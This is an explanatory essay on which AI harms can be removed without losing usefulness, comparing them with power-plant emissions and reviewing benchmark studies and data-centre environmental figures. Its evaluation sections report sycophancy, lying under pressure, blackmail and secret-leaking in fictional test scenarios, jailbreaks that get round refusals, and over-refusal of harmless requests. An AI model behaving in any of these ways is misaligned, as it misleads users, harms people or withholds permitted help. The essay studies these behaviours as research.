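# Which AI Harms Can Be Removed and Which Come with Capability

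## What does it mean to remove a harm and keep the service?

Artificial intelligence (AI) causes several kinds of harm, and many researchers expect worse ones as the systems improve. Its data centres draw power from polluting stations. Its answers are sometimes false and its decisions sometimes biased. It can help a criminal break into a computer network, and systems that act on their own occasionally do things nobody wanted. Developers can remove some of these harms and leave the product about as useful. Other harms come from the same ability that people pay for, so reducing them also reduces the benefit. It helps to know which harms are which, because a government has far more room to reduce a harm when it can keep the benefit.

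### Coal, wind and the same kilowatt-hour

Electricity is the easiest example of a service that can be kept while a harm is removed. A kettle boils just as fast on current from a wind farm as on current from a coal plant. The household wants hot water and light, and the carbon dioxide is a waste product of burning coal to supply them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, calls what the household wants an energy service. Its *Glossary* defines this as a benefit, such as mobility or a comfortable temperature, that people get from using energy or other resources.

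Analysts use life-cycle assessments to compare carbon emissions fairly. These add up the emissions from mining the fuel, building the plant, running it and taking it down. UNECE (2022), the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, did this for one kilowatt-hour of electricity delivered to the grid in twelve regions. The unit is grams of CO2-equivalent, which converts methane and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

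| Source of electricity | Grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 751–1,095 |
| Coal with carbon capture | 147–469 |
| Natural gas | 403–513 |
| Natural gas with carbon capture | 92–220 |
| Offshore wind | 12–23 |
| Onshore wind | 7.8–16 |

In the UNECE comparison, the lowest emissions figure for coal without carbon capture is about 47 times the highest for onshore wind. Most of wind's emissions come from making and installing the turbines. The American energy laboratory NLR put roughly 3,000 assessments onto common assumptions for its *Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization*, and also found that wind, solar and nuclear power emit considerably less than coal and gas. The UNECE comparison stops at the grid, so it leaves out the storage and extra power lines that a system with a lot of wind needs. UNECE warns that their impact may not be negligible.

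Switching from coal to wind prevents most early deaths from air pollution and accidents, as well as cutting carbon emissions. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* imagines a European town of 150,000 people that uses a billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. If the town ran on coal alone, air pollution and accidents would kill at least 25 people early every year. If it ran on wind alone, one person would die about every 25 years. The coal figure is based on older health research and on European plants with good pollution controls, and Our World in Data estimates that the worldwide rate could be four to nine times higher.

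### Externalities, by-products and entangled risks

Economists call the coal plant's smoke an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the example of a home owner who lives near a smokestack. The plant's managers count fuel and wages but have no reason to count the home owner's medical bills, so production looks cheaper to them than it is to society, and they produce too much. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. A company can respond to such a tax by producing less or, if engineers have found a way, by producing more cleanly. A harm can be an externality whether or not a cleaner way exists.

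*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the same idea to AI. When a court system buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its biases much more than the buyer does. The paper concludes that companies will spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, as is usual with externalities.

Abatement means reducing a harm at its source, at some cost. Carbon capture is the standard example. Equipment at the power station traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, and a pipeline takes it to a well for storage underground. By UNECE figures, this cuts the life-cycle emissions of the cleanest coal plants by about 80% and those of the dirtiest by about 57%. It doesn't reduce the phosphate that leaks into rivers from coal-mine waste, because that happens at the mine. The research group Zero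 Carbon Analytics notes that people still argue over how well capture works, since that depends on how much gas the equipment catches and how long it stays underground.

The main distinction is between separable by-products and capability-entangled risks. A separable by-product is a harm that engineers can largely remove while keeping the service nearly as good and as cheap. A capability-entangled risk comes from the same ability as the benefit, so reducing the risk also reduces the benefit.

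An ordinary car has both harms that can be removed and harms that come with the service. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. The faulty brake was a separable by-product of getting around by car, because a garage can replace it and leave the car just as useful. Speed gets passengers to their destination sooner, but it also makes a crash worse. The same paper lists a speed limit on self-driving cars as a "performance cost" of safety, because the limit takes away part of what the buyer wanted. Both harms are externalities, since either can fall on a pedestrian who had no part in buying the car, so knowing who is harmed doesn't tell us how easily the harm can be removed.

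### Why one training process gives many abilities

Whether developers can remove an AI harm and keep the service depends partly on how a language model gets its abilities. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text by predicting what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the next predictions a little better. The text includes chemistry papers, French novels, court rulings and computer code, and a model cannot predict all of that well without picking up some chemistry, French, law and programming. Developers don't write a separate module for each subject. Some of what the model learns is useful for nearly every task, such as following a long argument or breaking a problem into steps. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to solve problems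 whose answers a computer can check, and this often helps with tasks that were not in the training.

General capability is the broad competence that raises a model's scores on many unrelated tasks at once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. One of its examples is a biology model that can solve chemical synthesis equations and also draw up treatment plans. Such a model might help a chemist looking for a poison for much the same reasons that it might help one looking for a medicine.

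The skills in a model overlap, which makes entanglement plausible but doesn't prove it for any particular harm, because the skills are also partly separate. A developer might be able to leave a narrow set of facts about one dangerous germ out of the training text and lose very little, but removing the model's ability to reason about biology would ruin it for medicine.

### The comparison with climate change

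The claim examined here is that climate policy could target a by-product, while some AI risks have no by-product to target. People who buy electricity don't want the carbon dioxide emitted in generating it, so governments could push for lower emissions without asking people to go without heating. The falling cost of clean energy made this easier. But if a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, a security team can use that ability to fix them and a thief can use it to exploit them. The harm comes from the same ability as the service, so a regulator can't require the developer to filter it out as a separate by-product. If this is right, policy towards such risks has to accept a less capable model, control who uses it, or strengthen whatever it might attack.

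There are still good reasons to compare AI risk with climate change. The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that in both cases a wide range of effects is "mediated through a single channel". Heat waves, drought and rising seas all follow from the level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. In the essay's view, targeted misinformation, job losses and a possible machine takeover all follow from rising AI capability. Transport, rice farming, deforestation and cement all add greenhouse gases, while bigger budgets, better training methods, better network designs and custom chips all raise AI capability. The essay concludes that people who worry about different AI harms should form one movement, much as climate campaigners did instead of setting up separate organisations for effects such as sea-level rise.

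This may well be sound political advice, but it compares greenhouse gas, which is waste, with capability, which is the product. Energy use would be a closer counterpart to capability, and the writer pairs the two this way when the essay turns to remedies. The first solutions that came to mind, using far less energy and halting the development of advanced AI models, were drastic and burdensome. Innovation may then lighten the burden, through better solar panels for climate and, for AI, through alignment techniques, which are methods for getting a model to do what its developers and users intend.

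Solar panels could remove the harm and keep the service because it turned out that people can have the energy without the carbon. Alignment techniques could do the same only if people can have the useful capability without the danger. Perhaps they can for some dangers, but a single channel is compatible with either answer, and the essay contains no test that would decide between them.

The writer sees part of the difficulty. Many clean technologies are now cheaper than dirty ones, so even people who don't care about the climate adopt them, and the writer doubts that safe AI will ever have that advantage over unsafe AI. The writer suggests that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons may be a better model in this respect, and grants that slowing AI down means giving up beneficial uses. Rebuilding the world's energy system takes many trillions of dollars. The writer expects AI safety measures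 to cost a trivial amount in comparison, but says in a footnote that this excludes the opportunities lost by not rushing ahead with unsafe systems. Where a risk is hard to separate from capability, those opportunities may be worth more than the money spent on safety.

It is also doubtful that all AI harms run through one channel. That picture fits hacking or a machine takeover much better than it fits pollution. Gipiškis and colleagues use the term "risk source" for anything that, alone or in combination, has the potential to give rise to risk, and their catalogue covers training data, testing, deployment, cybersecurity and much else. A data centre's emissions depend on how much power it uses and where the power comes from, and running a more capable model on the same machines need not increase them. Bias can come from lopsided training data. When a harm has its own source, developers can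 target that source. The essay's example of a possible early victory is also of this kind. It is a rule that AI companies must watermark what their models generate, once somebody invents a robust way to do it. A watermark helps people recognise machine-made text or pictures, and it need not make the model any worse at producing them.

### A scale, and the question of what counts as the service

Few harms are at either extreme. A harm's position between them depends on its removal cost, which is the share of the service lost, or the extra money spent, for a given cut in the harm. Replacing coal with wind is close to the separable end, and a speed limit is some way towards the other. Coal with carbon capture falls in between, because the customer gets the same electricity but the company has to pay for equipment, chemicals and a storage well, and a good part of the carbon still escapes. A harm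 can also move along the scale as technology changes. Measuring the removal cost for an AI model requires its own methods because a model, unlike a power station, has no single output to meter.

People have to decide what the service is before they can measure it. If it is a kilowatt-hour delivered to the grid at some point in the year, wind supplies it as well as coal. If it is a kilowatt-hour at seven on a still winter evening, wind needs to be backed up by storage or another kind of plant, and the carbon is harder to remove than the table suggests. If the service is a warm room, insulation provides some of the warmth without electricity.

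The same choice comes up in AI, with larger consequences, as in the case of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues report Microsoft's warning that the technology could be used to violate people's privacy or suppress their political speech. If the service is unlocking a phone, the maker can build a system that compares the owner's face with one stored picture and cannot search a crowd, and the owner loses nothing. But a system for finding a missing child in a railway station has to search the crowd, and a secret police force could use the same system to find a dissident. For some products of this sort, a company may see no way to prevent the harm except by refusing to build them, which Askell and colleagues count as lost revenue.

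Whether a harm counts as separable depends on how the service is described, which leaves room for bad-faith argument or confusion. Someone who wants to call a harm separable can describe the service narrowly, for example as help with homework, so that almost any dangerous knowledge can be removed without loss, while someone who wants to call the same harm inseparable can describe the service as everything an expert might ask for. If a virologist and a schoolchild use the same model, removing its knowledge of viruses would make it much less useful to the virologist but hardly affect the schoolchild.

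## How can one tell whether a harm is separable?

The most direct way to find out whether a harm is separable is to remove it and see what else the model loses. But this isn't possible when nobody yet knows how to remove the harm, and training a large model twice is expensive. So researchers also check whether the harm is worse in more capable models, whether it grows as models get larger, and whether it returns after developers seem to have removed it. The four tests measure different things, and their results are easy to confuse.

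### Removing the harm and measuring the loss

The removal test needs a measurement of the harm and a measurement of the service, each taken before and after the change. Two fractions then describe the result:

Cut in harm = (harm before − harm after) ÷ harm before

Removal cost = (service before − service after) ÷ service before

A removal cost means little unless the reduction in harm is also given, since a developer who changes nothing has a removal cost of zero. If the developer maintains the full service by spending more, the removal cost is the extra spending as a share of the original spending.

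In an invented example, a model answers 75 of 100 multiple-choice questions about chemical weapons correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25 right, and the model's knowledge accounts for the other 50. The developer retrains the model without certain chemistry texts, and the score drops to 35, which is 10 above guessing. The harm has fallen by (50 − 10) ÷ 50, or 80%. The model's score on 1,000 ordinary questions slips from 800 to 784, a 2% loss in useful performance. Suppose the developer also cuts the model's success at breaking into computers by 80%, and a security team that used the model to find 60 flaws in its own software now finds 15. That is a 75% loss in useful performance. On these figures, the weapons knowledge is close to a separable by-product, and the hacking is a capability-entangled risk.

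The 2% loss may still be large for some users. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 ordinary questions are about chemistry, and all 16 lost answers are among them. If the model used to get 40 of those 50 right, it now gets 24, so a chemist loses 40% of the correct answers. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, can only detect losses in the subjects it covers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that a benchmark can give consistent scores and still leave out much of what it should measure.

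Researchers who train models to be safer often call the resulting loss of capability a "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts how complicated a method is to implement, because developers are more likely to adopt one that fits into their existing training.

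The measured loss from removing a harm depends heavily on the method. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to refuse directly made it safer than an alternative called SafeChain did, but also reduced its reasoning accuracy more. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested ways of keeping medical knowledge out of small models. Filtering the training text token by token removed as much medical knowledge as dropping whole documents, and did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. The size of the model may matter less than the training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured the loss as extra refusals of sensitive questions. Across 17 models, size hardly predicted these refusals, but successive stages of training increased them within two model families.

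If a method removes a harm with little loss of performance, that is good evidence that the harm is separable, provided the tests cover the uses people care about. A large loss shows only the limits of that method, since another might remove the harm with less loss. Similarly, an engineer who knew about carbon capture but not wind turbines would overestimate the cost of low-carbon electricity.

### Comparing many models

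The cross-model test needs no retraining. Researchers score existing models for general capability and for some harm, then check whether the two scores are correlated. Ren, Basart and colleagues introduced the version described here in *Safetywashing* (2024) because they worried that a company could build a more capable model and advertise its higher score on a supposed safety benchmark as progress on safety.

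Ren and colleagues started with 26 chat models whose parameters anyone can download, from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and their scores on twelve standard benchmarks of mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most between models. This sum, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores, and a model's value on it is its capability score. Capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

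Next they ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark. They flipped the safety scales where necessary, so that a higher score always means a safer model. Spearman's correlation compares two such rankings. If d is the gap between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 100%, reversed rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give a figure near zero. A strongly negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

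| What the benchmark tests | Correlation of safety with capability |
|---|---|
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge of biology | −87.5% |
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge of hacking | −86.0% |
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge of chemistry | −81.1% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Avoiding bias on ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Avoiding common American stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
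| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and the research group Epoch AI found a median of 73% in a newer collection. So TruthfulQA is about as closely tied to capability as one capability benchmark is to another. Ren and colleagues count anything under 40% as low, which suits their aim of catching companies that pass off capability as safety. By that rule −87% and a figure near zero both count as low, but they should be read differently when judging separability.

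Weapons-related knowledge and sycophancy both grow with capability. WMDP, the weapons benchmark, is a multiple-choice exam that counts wrong answers as safe. It measures knowledge, and models with more general knowledge tend to have more weapons-related knowledge too. Sycophancy is a behavioral tendency, and its rise with capability is harder to predict.

Bias shows little relation to capability on these three tests, which suggests that it has separate causes that developers can work on. The evidence is weak, though, because a correlation of 33% among 26 models is, by a standard approximation, compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to above 60%. The BBQ correlation also changes from 31% among base models, which have not yet had chat training, to −37% among chat models.

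More capable models give fewer false answers of the kind TruthfulQA tests for. A model that repeats a health myth often does so because it lacks the ability to recognize the myth as false, so developers reduce this harm as they improve the product.

The choice of measure can change which of these patterns a harm fits. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues scored calibration in two ways on the same exam. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, and root mean squared calibration error at 20.1%. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it mostly tracks accuracy.

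### How well arguments predicted the results

Ren and colleagues set out the arguments people make for and against each field of safety research, many of which are about separability. One is that bias will disappear without special effort, since a more intelligent model understands racism better and developers can simply tell it not to be racist. Another is that a truly intelligent system won't fall for silly tricks, so resistance to trickery will also come with capability.

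The argument about tricks holds for only some tricks. On ANLI, a collection of reasoning problems chosen because they fooled earlier models, safety correlates with capability at 81.5%. But for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the correlations range from −28% to −43%. Without measurements, one would have had little reason to expect such different results, and Ren and colleagues conclude that "intuitive arguments are a poor predictor of empirical correlations".

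They overstate this a little. They had no predictions recorded in advance to score, and they chose the arguments themselves and labeled them dubious in the headings. They also left out the arguments about weapons-related knowledge because its negative correlation with capability seemed obvious, and that guess was correct. Their finding is still a good reason to distrust a claim of entanglement that rests only on a plausible story about shared skills, and a claim of separability that rests only on a plausible story deserves the same distrust.

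### Why correlation doesn't prove inseparability

Across encyclopaedias of different sizes, the number of pages about poisons would correlate almost perfectly with the number about painting, because thicker encyclopaedias have more of both. Yet a publisher could remove the article on nerve gas without changing the articles on painting.

Weapons-related knowledge in language models seems to be such a case. Bigger models trained on more text learn more about everything, including germs, which is enough to produce correlations of −81% to −88%. Yet developers can filter much of this dangerous knowledge out of the training data with little effect on other knowledge, as in the experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The cross-model test compares only models that companies chose to build, and it may be that none of those companies tried to leave the dangerous knowledge out. For the same reason,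 a finding that more capable models are more persuasive would not establish that persuasiveness is inseparable from capability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Removing one ability could leave the others largely intact in the contingent world but severely damage them in the deep one.

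Epoch AI's data contain a little evidence for the contingent world. The first principal component captures about half of the variation. A second, much weaker component separates out models that are good at acting on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and these are Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The essay calls this weak evidence because the second component is only borderline significant.

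Comparing two models that are about equally capable can be more informative than a correlation across all models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks. Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral Large scored 47% and 44% on a hard science exam, but 0.75 and 0.24 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. If harmful behaviour came strictly with capability, a gap that wide would be surprising. The comparison isn't perfect, because AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and two models with equal exam results may differ in their skill with tools.

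### What newer studies changed

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 models and 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight that ranked models unreliably. Safety again fell strongly as capability rose on their group of "unsafe behaviour" benchmarks, which includes the weapons exam and a sycophancy test. Their main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

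The study also suggests that some of the other benchmarks may not measure what they are meant to. Benchmarks of the same trait should rank models in roughly the same order, but Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of bias, of refusal and of spotting unsafe content often disagreed with others in their own group. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A sexist model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. A developer can therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without reducing its prejudice, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

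Two harms may seem to rise and fall together only because researchers graded them the same way. Benchmarks that used another language model as the judge resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did.

Desai and colleagues also give an example of a drawback that a capability score can miss. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The twelve benchmarks behind the capability score in *Safetywashing* are mostly exams, so a model could become more annoying to use without its score dropping. A weak correlation with capability therefore doesn't prove that a harm can be removed with little loss of usefulness. The link between the two kinds of refusal also doesn't prove that every developer has to accept both.

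Truthfulness includes both accuracy and honesty, and more capable models can be more accurate without being more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first put models in situations that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a misleading press release, and then asked them about the same fact neutrally. It counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answers. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government work, found that GPT-5 was the most accurate and the least honest, although accuracy and honesty had a slight positive correlation across all the models it tested. The 81% for TruthfulQA is therefore about mistakes, and it would be wrong to extend it to lies.

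Small samples can show a trade-off where none exists. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −64% among seven models between two agent-safety benchmarks, AgentHarm and a test of how well a model recognises harmless records as harmless. With 18 models, the correlation was 2%. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. A correlation between capability and safety also weakened with more models. Among 21 models it was −44%, with the more capable ones more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but among 40 models it was −16%.

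The range of models tested also affects how strongly benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering models released many years apart tend to correlate strongly with each other, because an old model will do worse than a new one on almost anything. Testing models that range from tiny to huge is likely to inflate correlations in the same way.

### Making models larger

The scaling test measures whether the harm grows as developers use more training data, parameters or computing power. It is mainly useful for forecasting. If a harm shrinks with scale, companies will probably reduce it without special effort, but if it grows, somebody has to work on reducing it.

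In practice, the scaling test overlaps considerably with the cross-model test. Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety benchmarks with training computation, which they could estimate for 21 of their 26 chat models, and the results hardly changed. The correlations were 83% for TruthfulQA, −67% for sycophancy and −83% to −91% for the weapons exam. Among base models, capability and computation correlated at 96.5%. The scaling test is more informative when researchers compare models of different sizes that one company trained in the same way, because this removes differences between companies. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they compared capability and safety within each of six companies. Some of the correlations were positive and others negative, and they averaged near zero.

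Trends can also reverse. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned to imitate human misconceptions more faithfully. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. By 2024 larger models were doing better, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted more falsehoods with every new generation.

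Something similar happened with eleven tasks that researchers had collected because larger models did worse on them. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. On six of the eleven, performance fell up to a certain model size and then rose. The paper's explanation is that these tasks contain a tempting but wrong task, which only a large enough model can ignore. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that trends have also reversed for the worse. A harm that has stayed flat or fallen so far may therefore grow later.

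Developers may be able to remove a harm even if it increases steadily with capability. Similarly, a bigger power station burning the same coal emits more carbon, but electricity can be generated without emitting carbon.

### Bringing the harm back

When an altered model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, it may have lost the knowledge or only learned not to show it. To tell which, testers can use a recovery test, in which they train the model on dangerous material and count how many examples it needs before the harm returns. They then do the same with a similar model that never had the knowledge. If the altered model needs far fewer examples, much of the knowledge was probably still there.

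Later training can also undo a removal by accident. In *Safety Tax*, training that made models better at reasoning also made them less safe, and the developers needed another round of safety training to restore their safety. If a harm returns whenever someone improves the model for an ordinary purpose, it must be removed again each time, which a single before-and-after measurement would miss.

Testers can also supply the missing information by pasting a document into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. If a model with no knowledge of a certain germ becomes dangerous as soon as it reads two papers about it, the facts were separable, but the model still has the ability to understand and apply them. A model without that ability would need much more than the papers to become dangerous.

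How much recovery matters depends on what access people have to the model. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model. Customers of a model that runs on a company's servers have much less control over its training, though they can usually give it documents.

If testers bring the harm back in the recovery test, it was recoverable, but if they fail, a more skilled or better-funded team might still succeed. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every forbidden request when the testers used a single jailbreak, but no model had a perfect score when they averaged the results of three. The filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* held up against deliberate retraining. Reports of such attempts are most useful when they state how many examples and how much computing power the testers used, because an attacker gains little from starting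 with the filtered model if retraining it takes as much of both as teaching a fresh one.

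## Can AI run without the pollution from data centres?

AI could run without most of the pollution from its data centres, though at present it doesn't. The term "energy use" covers several problems with different remedies. The power stations that supply a data centre may emit carbon dioxide, and many data centres evaporate water to cool their machines. On-site generators can pollute the air nearby, and suddenly adding such a large customer can strain the local grid. Engineers know how to supply the same computing with far less carbon, water and exhaust, and how to ease the strain on the grid, but the computing would still need electricity.

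### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, which would supply a town of 150,000 for a year in Our World in Data's example. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, and data centres accounted for about 1.7% of that. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world total. Electricity use is growing fastest in data centres built for AI. It rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

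A single question to a chatbot uses very little electricity. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the power used by the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant. They added the power used for cooling and by the idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods, then divided by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. Such differences in method help explain why published estimates vary so widely.

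The 0.24 watt-hour figure for Gemini excludes the energy for training the models. It is also a median, so the most demanding prompts barely affect it. The IEA notes that making videos, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. At a thousand times the Gemini figure, one task would use 240 watt-hours, enough to run the television for more than two hours.

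The electricity needed for a given answer can fall. Google cut the energy of its median prompt 33-fold in a year, mostly by changing its models. Some newer models, for example, activate only a small part of themselves for each piece of text. In another technique, a small model drafts the answer and a large one checks it. But developers can also use the saved electricity for more computation, which generally increases capability, as Ren and colleagues' comparison of base models suggests. A cap on a developer's electricity would therefore limit its models' capability unless efficiency made up the difference, while a cap on its carbon emissions would not necessarily do so.

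### The carbon from one terawatt-hour

The table shows the yearly emissions of a data centre that uses 1 TWh a year, or a steady 114 megawatts. They are based on UNECE's life-cycle figures for gas and onshore wind. The middle row assumes that wind and batteries cover four-fifths of the electricity and gas covers the rest, and it leaves out the emissions from making the batteries.

| Supply | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year | Cut compared with gas |
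|---|---|---|
| Gas | 403,000–513,000 | – |
| Four-fifths wind, one-fifth gas | 87,000–115,000 | about 78% |
| Onshore wind | 7,800–16,000 | 96–98% |

If the clean supply, including storage, costs $30 more per megawatt-hour than gas, the data centre pays an extra $30 million a year, or roughly $60 to $80 for each tonne of carbon it avoids by switching entirely to wind. If it only answered median Gemini prompts, it could answer about 4.2 trillion a year, and the extra cost would be less than a thousandth of a cent each. The $30 is an assumption, and in some places the true figure may be zero. McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*, reports that most power company executives consider solar panels with batteries the fastest and cheapest new source of electricity.

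Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in roughly $400 billion in 2025 and used 44 TWh of energy, according to the environmental figures in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*. That is about $9 billion of revenue per TWh, so the extra $30 million per TWh for clean supply would be 0.3% of revenue. Alphabet earns much of its money from advertising, though, and a company that sells only AI may earn far less per TWh. If it earned $1 billion per TWh, the extra cost would be 3% of revenue. If clean supply also cost $100 more per megawatt-hour instead of $30, the share would be 10%, which customers would notice, though the AI's answers would be just as good.

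The example leaves out a large source of carbon, which is making the equipment. NewClimate Institute (2026) attributes about half of the big technology companies' emissions to data-centre electricity and the other half to their suppliers' factories, mainly those that make semiconductors. Alphabet's capital goods, which include servers, network equipment and new buildings, accounted for about 9 million tonnes in 2025, or some 204,000 tonnes for each TWh of energy the company used. With this added to both the gas and wind cases, switching from gas to wind cuts the example's total by about two-thirds. This somewhat understates the benefit of wind, because Alphabet was building unusually fast and the equipment will last for years.

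Factories can also switch to clean power, but the company that buys the chips has less control over how they do it. Brandt (2026) writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google's suppliers in Asia and the Pacific depend on grids that are short of carbon-free electricity, partly because land is scarce and construction is expensive. Emissions from building materials may be easier to cut. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes a deal for steel from a Swedish plant whose process emits up to 95% less carbon.

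### Water and local air

Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. At that rate, the 1 TWh data centre would consume about a billion litres a year. Most of this is avoidable. Microsoft has a design that circulates liquid between the servers and the chillers in a closed loop, so none evaporates. It expects the design to save more than 125 million litres a year at each data centre.

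Cooling without evaporation can take more electricity, which is why operators use water. The increase would probably be modest. All of Google's overhead, including cooling, adds only 9% to the electricity its computers use. If giving up evaporation doubled that overhead, total consumption would rise by about 8%. Google already plans to cool new data centres with air wherever water is scarce. Even so, *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's water consumption rose 34% in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons.

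Companies also pay for projects that put water back into rivers and aquifers. Worldwide, Microsoft replenished more water than it withdrew in its 2025 financial year. A project on another continent does little for a town with a falling water table, and Microsoft says it is now concentrating on the watersheds where it operates.

Air pollution is most obvious where a company generates its own power. In 2024 xAI, which makes the Grok models, began running gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had an air permit for them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs the next spring. xAI said its temporary units complied with the law, and in July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Catalytic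 equipment can remove most of these from the exhaust, and a connection to a clean grid makes the turbines unnecessary. Buying wind power from another state can offset the carbon in the company's accounts, but it doesn't reduce the pollution that people near the turbines breathe.

### Emissions and pledges

The large companies promised deep cuts before the AI boom, but their emissions have since risen. Net zero means removing as much carbon from the air as a company emits, and carbon negative means removing more. The changes below come from the companies' 2026 disclosures, as reported by ESG Dive for Google, Tom's Hardware for Microsoft and Trellis for Amazon.

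| Company | Pledge | Latest year | Since baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030 | +18% | +81% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | +25% | +58% since 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | +16% | +58% since 2019 |

These totals combine emissions from several sources. Amazon's total includes its shops and delivery vans, but its emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34%, about twice as fast as the total. At Google, the growth came from suppliers, whose emissions rose by 25%, while emissions from its own operations fell by 2%.

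Part of the increase in Microsoft's reported emissions came from its decision to stop using certificates that let a buyer claim renewable power without causing anyone to build a new wind or solar farm. Purchased electricity went from nearly 2% of its reported emissions to 13%, which accounts for more than half of the year's rise. Dropping the certificates didn't increase actual emissions, but it showed that the earlier figures had understated them.

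### Matching by the year and by the hour

Google says it has matched all its electricity use with renewable purchases for nine years running, yet it still reports emissions from electricity. This is because the matching is annual and worldwide. A company buys as much renewable power as the electricity it used that year, whenever and wherever the wind or solar farm generated it. A data centre can run on gas every night and still match its consumption with surplus solar power from the middle of the day.

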